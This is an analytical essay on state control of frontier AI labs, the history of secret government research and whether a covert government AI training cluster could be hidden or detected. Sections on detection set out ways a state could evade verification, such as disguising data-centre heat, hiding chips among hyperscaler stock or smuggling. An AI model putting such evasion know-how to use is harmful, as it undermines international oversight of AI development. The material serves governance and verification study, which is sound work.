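The US government already gets models by contract. A June 2026 executive order added a voluntary way for agencies to test new models before release, and President Trump has raised the idea of public stakes in the labs, according to The Cairo Review. If a lab refused to cooperate, the government would need some power to compel it.

During its dispute with Anthropic in February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make the company change its terms, as the blogger jhallard recounts in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*. The act lets the president issue priority orders and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. The government could argue that Claude already existed, that the military needed it, and that only the contract had to change.

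Anthropic would have had reasonable grounds to reject a priority order. Under the rules, a supplier may reject an order if the buyer will not meet its regularly established terms of sale, or if the order is for something it does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons were such terms, and that it had never sold a Claude without them. The argument is stronger when the limits are part of the model's weights, because the government would then be ordering the company to train a new model. Some commentators think such an order would also raise constitutional questions. No court settled the matter, because the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead.

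Seizing the weights or the whole company would probably take a new law. The Defense Production Act's requisition powers lapsed long ago, and in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills on his own authority, even during the Korean War. The Constitution would also require the government to pay fair compensation, and investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, more than eight times the Pentagon's entire request for AI infrastructure. The Cairo Review considers formal nationalisation a distant prospect and expects Washington to tighten its control in stages while the labs stay private.

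Even with clear legal authority, the government might gain little from the weights alone. jhallard calls a seized model "a depreciating asset". By Raschka's dates, if the government had taken Claude Fable 5.1 on its release day, anyone could have downloaded a model with a similar score 64 days later. The advantage would last longer on difficult private tasks and in cyber, but probably less than a year. The training code, the data and the records of past experiments would be worth more, because a skilled team could use them to make the next model.

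That team might leave. Jhallard, who worked on the technical side of a frontier lab, imagines the government forcing Anthropic to remove a model's refusals. A few senior researchers resign, the others slow down, investors and customers lose confidence, and the state ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier. Resignations are a realistic threat. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and he returned within days. Many leading researchers are already rich, and California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

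The scenario depends on rival labs being able to hire the people who leave. Staff would have fewer places to go if the government took over several labs at once, and more reason to stay if they believed in the cause or the pay remained good. A government that left the managers and working methods alone would lose fewer people than one that tried to run the lab as a federal agency.

### Which routes end the dependence on companies?

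| Route | Cost | Capability lag at first | If companies stopped developing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting open weights | Millions of dollars | Probably 6–10 months | No better base model |
| Distilling a closed model | Under $1 million for 10 billion tokens, plus a strong base model | Probably several months | No better teacher |
| Taking a company's weights | Legal conflict, possibly compensation | Close to zero | No successor without a training team |
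| Taking over a whole lab | Possibly hundreds of billions of dollars | Close to zero | Could continue if the staff stayed and the chips were available |

Adapting a company's model, distilling it or taking its weights does not count as building a frontier model without commercial labs, because the government has to go back to a company for each new generation. Taking over a whole lab does count once the state can direct the lab's staff and computers, although companies would have created almost everything the state took.

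Government staff could also use an adapted open-weight model temporarily for their daily work, including writing training software, while they practised pre-training their own models. But it is tempting to keep relying on someone else's weights indefinitely, as Shanghai AI Laboratory's repeated use of Alibaba's weights suggests.

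## When has secret government research led the open world, and when has it trailed?

Secret government research has led the open world by a few months to more than 30 years. The longest leads came in spy satellites and stealth aircraft, which hardly anyone but governments wanted to buy. In computing and electronics, governments' early lead disappeared once companies had a mass market to sell to.

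### The atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, began with open science. Two chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms could split, and the news spread within weeks. President Roosevelt approved the full program in December 1942, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945. Its lead lasted about four years, until the Soviet Union, helped by spies inside the American project, tested its own bomb in August 1949.

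Most of the Manhattan Project's money went into factories. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending at $1.89 billion by the end of 1945. The plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made the uranium and plutonium, took 84 per cent of that. The Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs, and the separate research budget together took less than 8 per cent. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, found a peak of 125,310 employees in the project's own records, with at most a couple of thousand at Los Alamos. Turnover was so high that the project made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946.

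The government recruited much of its talent from abroad and from industry. Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, describes the role of refugee physicists such as Leo Szilard and Eugene Wigner, and notes that Britain sent scientists to every site. Companies built and ran the main plants. DuPont agreed to produce plutonium for its costs plus one dollar, partly because the public had accused it of profiteering in the First World War.

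No company was trying to build an atomic bomb of its own, and the government could claim whatever materials it needed. When copper for the magnets ran short, the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury. Germany was also a weaker competitor than the Americans feared, and was little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning.

### Codes and code-breaking

Cryptography offers the most exact comparisons, because both the secret papers and the open ones have dates. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and armed forces spent heavily on delivering keys safely. In January 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, proved that people could in principle exchange coded messages without first sharing a key. His idea, now called public-key cryptography, protects most online payments.

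Ellis could not find a practical method. Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had been at GCHQ for about six weeks, worked one out in an evening in 1973. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, *P* and *Q*, and gives out only their product, *N*. The sender turns a message *M* into a coded message *C*:

*C* = *M*^*N* mod *N*

The sender raises *M* to the power *N*, divides by *N* and keeps the remainder. Anyone who knows the primes *P* and *Q* can easily recover the message, but others would have to work them out from *N*, which takes far too long if the primes are large enough. Cocks's colleague Malcolm Williamson soon added other methods, including a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line.

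Ellis, in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, gives the dates of the secret papers and the open ones.

| Idea | GCHQ paper | Open paper | GCHQ's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography in principle | January 1970 | June 1976, Diffie and Hellman | 6 years 5 months |
| Method based on prime numbers | November 1973 | April 1977, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman | 3 years 4 months |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | August 1976 | November 1976, Diffie and Hellman | 3 months |
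| Method based on the "knapsack problem" | None | October 1977, Merkle and Hellman | None |

The three-month figure is too short, because Williamson had the idea well before he wrote it up. The knapsack method later proved weak, so GCHQ lost little by missing it.

GCHQ gained almost nothing from its lead. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, Cocks recalls that the agency studied his method seriously and concluded, correctly at the time, that it was too expensive to use. It would have needed special hardware and still been very slow. He learned from *Scientific American* that three MIT researchers had found the same method. GCHQ did not reveal its work until 1997, when the open versions were already in wide use.

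Secrecy lasted much longer for differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to break codes. IBM discovered it by 1974 while designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. An attacker has two messages encrypted with the same key and studies how the difference between them changes on the way through the cipher. DES mixes in the key with an operation written ⊕, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. For messages *a* and *b* and a key *k*:

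(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

The key cancels out, so the attacker can follow the difference between two messages without knowing the key. With enough such pairs, patterns in the output reveal parts of the key.

IBM designed DES so that differential cryptanalysis would need more than 10^14 messages chosen by the attacker. Coppersmith, one of the designers, explains in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that IBM kept the method secret after discussions with the NSA, because publishing it would have reduced America's advantage over other countries. IBM had known of the method for about 16 years when open researchers first published it in 1990.

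Schneier writes in *The Legacy of DES* that when IBM submitted its design, nobody outside the NSA had the expertise to analyse it. Coppersmith's account shows that IBM's own team had some of that expertise, but the field was tiny. As it grew, the agencies' advantage shrank. Bomgardner recounts in *Non-Secret Encryption* that Robert Kibler, an NSA mathematician, predicted in 1979 that outsiders would discover and spread ideas that only the agency had known. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui, a researcher at Mitsubishi Electric, published another powerful attack, linear cryptanalysis. DES had much less protection against it, which suggests that its designers had not foreseen it.

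### Spy satellites and stealth aircraft

President Eisenhower approved CORONA, the first American photographic spy satellite program, in February 1958. The first eight missions returned no pictures. The ninth succeeded in August 1960 and photographed more Soviet territory than all earlier U-2 spy plane flights combined, according to *CORONA* (McDonald, 1995). The early cameras could show objects as small as 25 to 40 feet across, and the later ones could show objects of about 6 feet.

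The open world took decades to catch up with CORONA. NASA's first Landsat satellite, launched in 1972, had a resolution of about 260 feet. In 1992 Russia began selling pictures comparable to CORONA's best, but its military satellites had taken them. The first commercial satellite to do better, Ikonos, launched in 1999, about 32 years after CORONA's best camera first flew. The Soviet Union, a rival state with the same goal, had a working spy satellite by 1962, only about two years behind CORONA.

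The Air Force and the CIA managed the CORONA program, and companies did most of the engineering. Lockheed integrated the system, Itek and Fairchild made the cameras, Kodak supplied the film, and General Electric built the capsule that brought it back to Earth. The companies could afford to fail repeatedly because the government was paying. Only 5 of the first 20 missions with the two earliest cameras produced usable photographs.

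Secret research gave the United States a long lead in stealth aircraft. Lockheed flew a secret test aircraft in 1977, and its F-117 entered service in 1983, five years before the Pentagon admitted that it existed. No other country had a stealth fighter in service until China's J-20 in 2017. Lockheed's method was partly based on a theory of how radar waves scatter from edges, which the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev had published in 1962 and the US Air Force had translated. The theory was public, but other countries lacked the money, the factories and years of practice in building such aircraft.

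### The NSA's early computers

The NSA and its predecessors led in computing for a much shorter time. After the Second World War, several companies refused to build code-breaking machines, which had few other uses and required secret clearances, so former naval officers founded Engineering Research Associates (ERA) in 1946 to build them. ERA delivered its ATLAS computer in December 1950, about three months before the Census Bureau accepted UNIVAC I, the first American computer built for commercial sale.

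The NSA's *Growing Up with Computers* says the agency probably did more than any other organisation to pioneer computer research. Some claims that it came first are overstated. Britain's Harwell laboratory had a fully transistorised computer running in 1955, yet *Influence of U.S. Cryptologic Organizations on the Digital Computer Industry* (Snyder, 1977) calls SOLO, delivered to the NSA in 1958, "undoubtedly the first" in the world. Snyder, a former NSA employee, also reports that SOLO needed about a year of debugging and that the agency dropped its plan to build many more.

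HARVEST was a clearer success. Before IBM delivered it in 1962, NSA planners expected it to do most of their jobs 100 to 200 times faster than existing equipment. The agency used it for 14 years, but IBM never built another.

The NSA's most ambitious attempt to stay ahead was LIGHTNING, a five-year, $25 million research program to make the agency's machines a thousand times faster. It began in 1957, and its eight main contractors produced 320 patent applications. Some of their components reached commercial computers, but Snyder concedes that most later computers relied on transistors and integrated circuits, which were easier to mass-produce. By the 1970s the leading computer companies could pay for most of their own research.

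### Where the state fell behind

In April 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed for encrypted telephones. It was meant to give users strong encryption while letting investigators with a warrant listen in. Each chip sent a 128-bit field containing the key for the call, encrypted so that only the government could read it. The receiving chip decrypted the call only if the field passed a validity check.

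Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found the weakness in 1994 using a sample device the NSA had given him. The validity check was only 16 bits long, so a random field had a one in 65,536 chance of passing. A user could try random fields until one passed, then use the strong encryption without investigators being able to recover the key.

NIST, the government's standards agency, replied in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* that the flaw did not weaken users' security and that the designers had knowingly accepted it. It also pointed out that the trick took about 28 minutes, too long for setting up a telephone call. That is a fair defence of the NSA's skill, but it did not help sell the chip. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, thinks the plan would have failed anyway, because it required expensive hardware when software encryption was becoming almost free.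 AT&T was the only company that made a full product with the chip.

The NSA had a costlier failure with Trailblazer, a program to sort through intercepted internet and mobile phone traffic. It began around 2000, relied heavily on contractors, and reportedly cost over $1 billion before the agency abandoned it in 2006. Some NSA staff said a small in-house team had already built a better system, ThinThread, for a few million dollars. Managers doubted it could handle the agency's full volume of traffic, and nobody tested it at that scale. The agency was struggling because telephone and internet companies were changing the world's networks faster than it could rebuild its tools.

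The Soviet state controlled its whole computer industry and still fell behind. Its engineers had designed capable computers, such as the BESM-6, but in the late 1960s the government decided to copy IBM's System/360 instead. This gave it access to a large body of existing software and replaced a jumble of incompatible designs. IBM had delivered its first System/360 in 1965, but the Soviet bloc's copies didn't go into production until around 1972, when IBM was already selling the next generation. Copying made a lag inevitable, but the country also fell behind because its factories struggled to make reliable chips and disk drives, and their customers could not take their business elsewhere.

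American military electronics lost its lead as the civilian market grew. In 1962 the US government bought practically every integrated circuit the country made, mostly for missiles and spacecraft. By the mid-1990s the military's share of the chip market was 1 or 2 per cent, and its specially certified parts were often older and much more expensive than commercial ones. In June 1994 Defense Secretary William Perry ordered the armed forces to use commercial standards wherever they could.

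### Two open programs that missed their aims

Governments have also fallen short in open research, so secrecy did not cause all these failures. Japan's Fifth Generation project ran from 1982 to 1992 and cost about ¥54 billion. It set out to build computers that reasoned with logical rules, ran many processors in parallel and understood ordinary language. The project produced working parallel machines, but few people wanted specialised computers because ordinary commercial ones had become so fast and cheap. It also came nowhere near its aims in language. Its defenders reply that it trained a generation of Japanese researchers and advanced parallel programming, and that outsiders had exaggerated what it promised.

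The Pentagon's DARPA responded with the Strategic Computing program, on which it spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. DARPA promised a self-driving military vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles. The vehicle could follow a road slowly in good conditions but was far from ready for a battlefield. The program also supported work on parallel computers and speech recognition that proved useful later. A much more modest AI tool than those promised was used to plan military transport around the time of the 1991 Gulf War, and DARPA officials said it had repaid the agency's whole investment in AI.

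### What the leads had in common

The next table compares the cases. Several of the entries are matters of judgement.

| Case | State almost the only buyer? | State controlled a scarce input? | Progress needed a mass market? | A few experts enough? | Work done by companies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Yes | Yes, uranium and wartime materials | No | No | Most | Led by 4 years |
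| Public-key cryptography | At first | No | Only for practical use | Yes | None | Led by months to 6 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | No, banks also wanted encryption | No | No | Yes | IBM designed DES | Led by about 16 years |
| CORONA | Yes | Yes, rockets and launch sites | No | No | Most | Led the open market by about 30 years |
| Stealth aircraft | Yes | Partly, test ranges and radar data | No | Only for the first design | Most | Led by over 30 years |
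| NSA computers | At first | No | Yes | At first | Most | Led briefly, then overtaken |
| Clipper | No | No | Yes | Yes | Manufacturing | Failed |
| Trailblazer | Yes | Yes, intercepted messages | No, but it had to keep up with one | Disputed | Most | Failed |
| Soviet computers | Yes | Yes, all factories | Yes | No | None | Trailed by about 7 years |
| Military electronics | At first | No | Yes | No | Nearly all | Led, then trailed |
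| Fifth Generation | No | No | Yes | No | Much | Missed its aims |
| Strategic Computing | Partly | No | Partly | No | Much, with universities | Missed its aims |

The clearest difference between the cases is whether progress depended on a mass market. Where it required making something cheaply in huge numbers, the state either trailed from the start or lost its lead. A chipmaker that sells millions of chips can spend more on the next design, and learns more about avoiding defects, than one that sells a few thousand to an army. Spy satellites didn't depend on a mass market because governments needed only small numbers of them.

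Being the only buyer helped but was not enough. The Soviet state was the only large buyer of Soviet computers, and the NSA was the only customer for Trailblazer. Controlling a scarce input did not guarantee success either. It mattered greatly for the bomb, because enriched uranium was the hardest part to obtain, but much less for Trailblazer, because the NSA already had more intercepted messages than it could read.

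Agencies gained some of their clearest leads in a small field, where one or two gifted people could put them ahead. But such leads are easily lost, because an idea that comes to one mathematician in an evening can come to another. The agencies' best protection was that so few outsiders were working on the same problems.

Both the successes and the failures usually involved companies, so company involvement doesn't distinguish them. But every large engineering success relied on industry. Of the successes, only GCHQ's mathematics needed no outside help.

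### Leads that nobody has disclosed

These cases are not a fair sample, because outsiders can only count secrets that have come out. GCHQ waited 24 years to reveal Cocks's method. CORONA took its first pictures in 1960, and the US government declassified the program only in February 1995, according to *Corona Facts*, published by the NRO, the agency that runs American spy satellites. If a lead that an agency gained in 2010 stayed secret as long as CORONA did, the public might not learn of it until the 2040s.

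Ellis explains that agencies normally reveal such work only when secrecy no longer benefits them. GCHQ and IBM both disclosed their work after open researchers had published the same ideas. An agency that found something nobody outside has rediscovered would have good reason to keep it secret. The public record therefore probably understates secret leads in mathematics, where a few people can work without leaving much trace.

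Accidental discoveries occasionally let outsiders compare secret work with open research. In 2012 security companies discovered Flame, a spying program that press reports attributed to the United States and Israel. To pass as a genuine Microsoft update, it used an unpublished variant of an attack on MD5, a cryptographic function. Academic researchers had demonstrated the same general kind of attack several years earlier. This evidence suggests that Flame's makers, though clearly skilled, were roughly level with open research.

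Agencies have reasons to hide failures too. Trailblazer became notorious mainly because insiders complained and journalists investigated. Other secret programs may have spent as much and achieved as little.

### Do these conditions hold for frontier AI?

Governments are minor customers for frontier AI compared with businesses and the public. The mass market matters even more for hardware, since chipmakers can afford to develop new generations of AI chips so often because hyperscalers buy so many. In both respects, frontier AI looks more like computers in the 1970s than satellites in 1960.

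Advanced chips are the scarce input, and no government owns many of them. A determined state could change this condition faster than the others. The US government could claim a large share of chips with priority orders, much as the Army claimed materials in the 1940s. If it also stopped the companies from buying chips, it would become the main customer, but the Soviet case suggests that chips might then improve more slowly.

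Few people know how to run the largest training runs, but a government researcher could still think of a better training method in one evening, as Cocks did with encryption. Methods that work on small models sometimes fail on large ones, so the agency would need to test the idea at a scale its machines couldn't handle, just as GCHQ lacked the machines to use Cocks's idea. It would also be competing with thousands of well-paid researchers looking for the same things, whereas in 1973 hardly anyone outside government worked on cryptography.

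Commercial labs now keep many of their best methods secret, so companies hold part of the lead over open research. In an early example, IBM kept differential cryptanalysis secret, although it did so partly for the NSA's sake.

Cryptography shows how far skill has spread outside government. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. Experts had examined HAWK for two years without finding the attack, which took the model 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. It effectively halves the strength of the key, so breaking a 128-bit key would take about 2^64 steps instead of 2^128. HAWK's designers withdrew the proposal the day after the announcement.

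A commercial model found the weakness in 2026, and the company published it. In the 1970s, such a discovery would most likely have come from an intelligence agency or a company working closely with one, and it might have stayed secret for years. The NSA may have already known about the weakness, but outsiders would have no way to tell.

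## Could such a program be hidden, and is there any sign of one?

A government could probably hide a cluster of tens of thousands of H100-equivalents, but not one the size of the largest commercial sites. There is no public sign that any government has secretly built a frontier model, and several events in 2026 suggest that the US government has not.

### Degrees of secrecy

The results of a known program are the easiest thing to keep secret. In a June 2026 executive order, President Trump told the NSA and two other agencies to maintain a "classified benchmarking process" for the hacking ability of new models, as Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) points out. The public knows these tests exist but may never learn the scores.

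A government can also leave a site in plain view and hide its purpose. China is building a huge command complex, known as Beijing Military City, near its capital. Webster speculates in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that it could contain a data centre for advanced AI, but he found no public evidence of large-scale computing there.

Hiding a program's existence is harder, though China did it for a while with a prototype machine for making advanced chips. Former engineers from the Dutch company ASML finished it in a high-security Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025, according to OODA Loop's *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West*, which summarises a December 2025 Reuters investigation. The prototype filled most of a factory floor, but a single machine uses far less power and gives off far less heat than a training cluster.

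### What a large cluster leaves behind

Almost all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat, so the cooling equipment often reveals the site. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how this sign becomes harder to spot as sites get smaller. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant, yet it fits into about 2,000 square metres. Few buildings that small have cooling towers, so it looks unusual from above. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container.

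Infrared cameras can detect the heat from a data centre. The satellite company SatVu advertises thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 metres, by day or night, according to DataCentreNews UK. A state could try to hide the heat by piping it into a river or building next to a steelworks, or it could put the cluster underground. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, caution that methods for finding underground construction may not distinguish a data centre from anything else.

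Power lines are also visible from space, but a military site might not need them. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s would need about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce. A cluster on the ordinary grid could be disguised as another business with steady, round-the-clock demand, such as a cryptocurrency mine. US officials have identified 137 of these mines, some as large as 500 megawatts.

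A builder also has to buy the chips, transformers, generators and cooling equipment. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest searching suppliers' records for signs of hidden sites. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) found that the United States relies on Chinese manufacturers for key data centre components, so a large order for a secret American program could alert China. Supply delays might also expose a Chinese program. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* quotes a prediction that American buyers would face unexplained delays if China diverted such components to its own use.

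A secret program's researchers also leave traces. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing new work on nuclear fission. He concluded that their governments had made the research secret, and wrote to Stalin. A halt in publication would reveal less today, because the commercial labs already publish little. But an intelligence agency could still notice if dozens of experienced people left the labs without appearing anywhere else. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier development, few enough for an agency to watch many of them.

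Even so, Scher considers AI research harder to detect than past weapons programs, since chips and data centres are the only inputs that take up much space. He cites a study that found developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A secret team could do that work in one room, but it would be much easier to find when it tested its ideas at full scale.

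### How likely is a hidden site to be found?

Koopmanschap and Barten judge the chances in words rather than percentages. The table combines their judgements with the size of the training run each site could complete in 100 days, at 16-bit precision and 25 per cent utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | Power | If nobody disguises the site | If a state disguises it | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
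| 100 | 0.1 MW | Almost impossible to find | Almost impossible to find | 2 × 10^23 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Hard to find | Very hard to find | 2 × 10^24 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly detectable | Could well stay hidden | 2 × 10^25 |
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but possible | 2 × 10^26 |

The largest site in the table could do a little under half of Grok 4's training run.

The 10-megawatt boundary comes from a single test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above that size and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one test is limited evidence and that intelligence agencies may do better. Agencies can combine sharper images with intercepted messages and informants. But they also have to work out what each building is for, and a 2023 estimate put the number of data centres worldwide above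 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated with 80 per cent confidence that China could hide 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute before an agreement with the United States took effect. The figures are quoted in a reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A*. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year ahead and that the United States, though competent, never gets clear proof. The group's scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so China could hide between 200,000 and 2.8 million. The same shares of the stock at the end of 2025 would be 20,000 to 280,000.

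Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports that the Plan A group expects investigators to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The estimate relies mainly on customer records and on large sites being easy to spot. But the group's members disagreed about covert projects while writing the scenario and remain very uncertain.

There appears to be no comparable estimate for a hidden American site. Outsiders have more evidence in the United States, where Epoch AI's researchers combine satellite images with land-use maps and permits for gas turbines, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. But a US agency would not need a hidden building, because it could rent part of a company's site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a data centre in Nebraska with 199,000 H100-equivalents, which cost about $9 billion. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as its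 user but labels this "speculative". If an intelligence agency were using one of the halls, the satellite images would look the same, though the company and some of its staff would have to know.

### Counting the chips

Sales and ownership records offer another way to look for a secret cluster. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. That leaves other owners with about 5.9 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten's breakdown of the same data helps to divide up this remainder.

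| Owner at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| The five largest hyperscalers | 14.3 million |
| Other companies that Epoch AI can identify | 1.4 million |
| Owners in China | 1.1 million |
| All others, a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners | 3.4 million |

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of the last group, leaving on the order of a million chips with no known owner. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A cluster that big would be nearly as large as Colossus 2 was in August 2026, and would need more than 800 megawatts even with GB200 chips. Chip records alone therefore can't rule out a secret cluster of this size, but it would be extremely hard to hide from satellites.

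A smaller cluster could easily fall within the margin of error. One per cent of the world total is about 200,000 H100-equivalents, as many as the whole Omaha site. The 90 per cent range for OpenAI's compute alone spans 940,000 H100-equivalents. The data also leaves out some chipmakers, including Sugon, which supplied the Zhengzhou cluster.

Smuggling shows how many chips can evade a government that is trying to track them. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is about 3 per cent of the world's stock, more than twice the upper end of the AI Futures Project's range. An agreement with inspections should catch more than export controls did, and the smuggled chips probably went to many separate buyers. Still, investigators can document only a small part of the trade. C4ADS (2026),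 a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million, which is fewer than 500 chips at around $30,000 each.

A secret American program could run entirely on chips counted in the hyperscalers' 71 per cent, because ownership data would normally count the chips in the agencies' classified Amazon cloud as Amazon's. Searching among the chips with unknown owners may therefore miss such a program.

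### Is there a secret frontier model now?

If the NSA had its own model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, it would probably have used it to check the government's networks. In June 2026 a US official said that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems within hours, during a joint test with the intelligence agencies (Finley 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The same article quotes Senator Mark Warner's claim that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems", but the official said that finding a flaw within hours did not mean Mythos could exploit it that quickly. In another account, reported by Defense One, a US official said Warner had misunderstood what the NSA's director told him.

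Even the cautious version suggests that no earlier tool had found these flaws and led to their repair. This is fairly good evidence against a secret model, but an agency might keep one for attacking foreign networks and hide it from the people who defend its own networks.

In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). This is weaker evidence that the NSA has no frontier model of its own, since an agency that had one would still want to test everyone else's. Kosiba also declined to identify the models the NSA relies on (Bennet, 2026, *Tim Kosiba*).

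The NSA's reaction to the labs' work on encryption is more revealing. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the agency that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. VandeHei (2026) writes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the news "spooked" the NSA and that the administration asked the labs to pause this work. In early December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the new standards designed to resist quantum computers.

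An agency whose secret model was ahead of the labs' models should have expected this. But the NSA may already have known about the weaknesses and worried about who else would learn of them. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the labs' work. The episode also shows that the government and several companies can keep an important secret for months.

Like the Mythos test, the agencies' shortage of chips and the Pentagon's hurried search for other suppliers after its break with Anthropic suggest that the government has no secret frontier model. A government that had one could have staged some of this as cover, but doing so would have been expensive and embarrassing.

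On the other side are the secret budgets, which could pay for a cluster somewhat larger than El Capitan without attracting much notice. The lack of public evidence also means less for a small program than for a large one. Suppose someone starts with a probability *p* that a secret program exists, and *d* is the chance that it would have left a public sign by now. If no sign has appeared, the probability should fall to:

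*p* × (1 − *d*) / (1 − *p* × *d*)

If a program starts with a probability of 10 per cent and had a 90 per cent chance of leaving a sign, finding no sign lowers its probability to about 1 per cent. If it had only a 10 per cent chance of leaving a sign, the probability falls to about 9 per cent. The starting figure is arbitrary, but the contrast holds for others. A secret American cluster on the scale of Colossus 2 is therefore very unlikely, while a secret team that adapts models on a few thousand chips is plausible.

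China publishes less about its government, so there is less evidence for or against a hidden program there. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* considers a future in which the country's strongest model stays inside labs and ministries and outsiders hear only rumours. But a company could build that model, and no public evidence shows that the state has built one itself. A frontier-scale secret cluster would also take a large share of the chips that Chinese companies badly want.

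### The price of secrecy

Secrecy slows research because people learn less from one another. A hundred researchers who can all talk freely form 4,950 possible pairs. If security officers divide them into five sealed groups of 20, only 950 pairs remain, 81 per cent fewer. Nobody can know in advance which of the lost conversations would have been useful, though most would not have been. During OpenAI's GPT-4.5 training run, for example, several faults that looked unrelated turned out to have one cause. Separate teams that each saw a single fault might have taken much longer to find it.

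The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that during the Manhattan Project, the young soldiers who ran calculating machines at Los Alamos solved three problems in nine months without knowing what the numbers were for. After he got permission to tell them, they solved nine in three months, which is nine times as fast. They also had more practice by then, which may account for some of the improvement. There is no public measurement of how much this kind of secrecy slows AI research.

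The physical precautions are demanding too. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes what a national project might need to protect its weights from the best foreign spies: sealed buildings with armed guards, separate laboratories that few people may move between, and constant monitoring of staff. After Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents in 2013, the agency began requiring two people to approve some sensitive actions. A similar rule in an AI training program could delay many routine changes.

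An isolated site would also put off recruits. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study on securing model weights, thinks such fears are exaggerated. Most researchers at a lab do not need to read the full weights directly, so the strictest rules could apply to a small group while everyone else worked fairly normally.

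Nevo's solution protects the weights but would not hide the program. If the program's existence were secret, even staff who never touched the weights would have to conceal their employer and their work. Recruiters could not tell candidates what the job was until the candidates had security clearance, which often takes months to get. The whole program would also have to stay small enough to avoid notice by satellites, however large a model it was meant to train.

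## If companies were restricted, could their work move into a classified program?

Their work could move into a classified program if the restriction applied only to companies and left their chips and staff free to work for the state. The US government could then probably have a model as good as the best of late 2026 within about a year. If the restriction also counted and tracked AI chips, a secret program would probably need several years, though it could take less time if the government had hidden a large stock of chips in advance or kept its military computers out of the count.

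### The argument and its premises

*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that a pause would push research underground and into countries with looser rules. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) writes that a lab that found supervision intolerable could "relocate, distribute, or open-source". He also expects governments to break agreements once keeping them becomes too burdensome.

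For frontier development to move into a classified program, four things have to be true of at least one state:

1. Its leaders want a frontier model, even though companies may no longer build one.
2. It can build the model without the companies.
3. It can do so under the terms of the restriction.
4. Nobody finds the program and stops it.

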